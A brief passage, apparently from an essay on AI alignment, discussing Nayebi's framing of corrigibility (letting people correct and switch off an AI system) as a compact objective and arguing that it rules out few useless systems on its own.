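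Nayebi suggests corrigibility as a small set of objectives. Roughly, a corrigible AI system lets people correct it and switch it off. This is much shorter than a list of all human values because it leaves most of them for people to express later, when they see what the system does. But like the rule that bank transfers must conserve money, it excludes few useless systems. A machine that does nothing and can always be switched off is corrigible, so someone still has to supply the text that makes the machine useful.
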